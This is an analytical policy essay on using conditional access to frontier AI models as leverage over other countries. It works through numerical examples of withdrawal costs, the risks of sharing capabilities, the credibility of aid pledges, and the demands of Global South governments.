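The value of conditional access is not the same as the leverage it provides. A country that loses access will use the next best thing, so

loss from withdrawal = value of conditional access − value of the best alternative

Suppose access to a frontier model is worth 100 a year to a country, and a free open-weight model is worth 60. If the country loses access, it can switch to the free model and be only 40 worse off. It will therefore follow a rule that costs it 30 a year to keep its access, but it does better to break one that costs 50. The threat of losing access is not enough to enforce the more costly rule, though the country might still comply because it wants the safety or fears some other penalty.

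The 40 also assumes that cheating always leads to withdrawal. If inspectors catch only half of violators, the expected loss is 20.

The sum changes quickly with the market:

| Situation | Conditional access | Best alternative | Loss from withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A free open-weight model exists | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| The free model improves | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| A rival power offers similar access without conditions | 100 | 90 | 10 |
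| The frontier model improves much faster than the free one | 150 | 60 | 90 |
| Public services depend on the frontier model, and switching costs 30 | 100 | 30 | 70 |

If Chinese developers, who are only months behind American ones, keep publishing their weights, the second and third rows look more realistic than the fourth for most everyday uses. Conditional access might still be valuable for the hardest scientific work, or for countries that lack the chips to run a free model well.

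A supplier has less leverage if countries can lose access for reasons beyond their control. The export controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026 cut off foreign customers regardless of what their governments had done. If uninterrupted access is worth 100 to a country and the free model is worth 60, a country that expects to be cut off a fifth of the time, and to use the free model meanwhile, would value the conditional offer at 92. It would then lose 32 instead of 40 if the supplier withdrew the offer. A supplier that wants to use access as an incentive should therefore publish its conditions and maintain access for countries that meet them.

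### Spreading danger and failing to pay

Sharing capable AI systems could help more people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. It may also worsen an AI race. Dennis and colleagues point out that technology transfers can bring a lagging country close enough to the leader that it decides to compete. Promising money can have the opposite effect, because losing the race matters less to a country that will share in the winner's gains. In the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, this amounts to lower enmity, which makes every team more careful. Sharing revenue with rivals therefore looks safer than sharing the means to build AI, provided they believe the promise.

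Developers can reduce the danger of sharing AI by keeping models on their own computers and limiting what customers can change. Donors can pay for narrow tools in health or farming, which are harder to misuse. Some sharing makes everyone safer. For example, the United States gives other governments, including China, data to help prevent satellite collisions, and there is a similar case for sharing tools that defend computer networks.

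Rich countries have a poor record on aid funding. In 2023 only five of 31 exceeded the UN's long-standing target of giving 0.7 percent of national income. In 2024 the United States pledged $100 million for AI capacity and access in developing countries, enough to buy about 3,200 H100 chips at roughly $31,000 each. A country can end up worse off after a broken promise than with no promise, because it may have planned its schools or hospitals around the help.

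Donors could make their promises more believable by paying before the recipients' obligations begin. The nuclear fuel bank worked this way, storing uranium before any country needed it. Under the Montreal Protocol, rich members pay into a fund for developing countries according to an agreed scale, and the money covers the extra cost of following the treaty. An AI fund could similarly pay for regulators and testing institutes in countries that cannot afford them.

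### Who benefits from the conditions

Leading countries may also use benefit sharing to stay ahead. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, advised the US government to keep building data centres with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, but with safeguards to prevent either country from overtaking the United States in computing power. It also recommended supporting useful AI applications abroad, partly to reduce other countries' demand for their own frontier computing. This is a sensible strategy for the United States, but a recipient could reasonably conclude that the offer is meant to keep it buying American AI instead of developing its own.

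The dependence in the last row of the table helps enforcement but harms the dependent country. A supplier could also use the threat that enforces the standards to win a UN vote or a trade concession. A government could restrict technology that would otherwise have spread through the market, then offer to relax the restriction in return for obedience. *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) also starts from existing imbalances of power, especially the rivalry between the United States and China.

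Governments outside the leading group mostly ask for more than cheap access. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said in Bridgetown that every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. She also argued that a state unable to understand and regulate AI systems cannot protect its people, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report. In July 2026 two civil society coalitions, the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance, asked the UN's dialogue on AI for a "Global South-led AI paradigm" based on human rights and environmental limits (*Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026)). Guterres told reporters in Bridgetown that AI was causing "the biggest transfer of power in the history of humankind", according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026).

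*Developing Countries Can’t Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race* (Grigorian, 2026) argues that high public debt leaves many poorer countries little money to build their own AI industries, but that they can feasibly help businesses adopt existing AI. For those countries, model access and training may be worth more than a small national data centre. Their governments may still want their own experts to test the AI they buy.

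Donors can share some benefits fairly without losing leverage. Suppose they give a country unconditional aid worth 20 a year, such as better internet connections for its clinics. The country now has 120 with frontier access and 80 without it, so it would still lose 40 if access were withdrawn. Leverage does fall when aid makes the free model a better substitute, as chips to run it on would. If such chips raised the free model's value from 60 to 75, the country would lose only 25. Regional pools could have this effect, so donors who care mainly about enforcement may be reluctant to pay for them.
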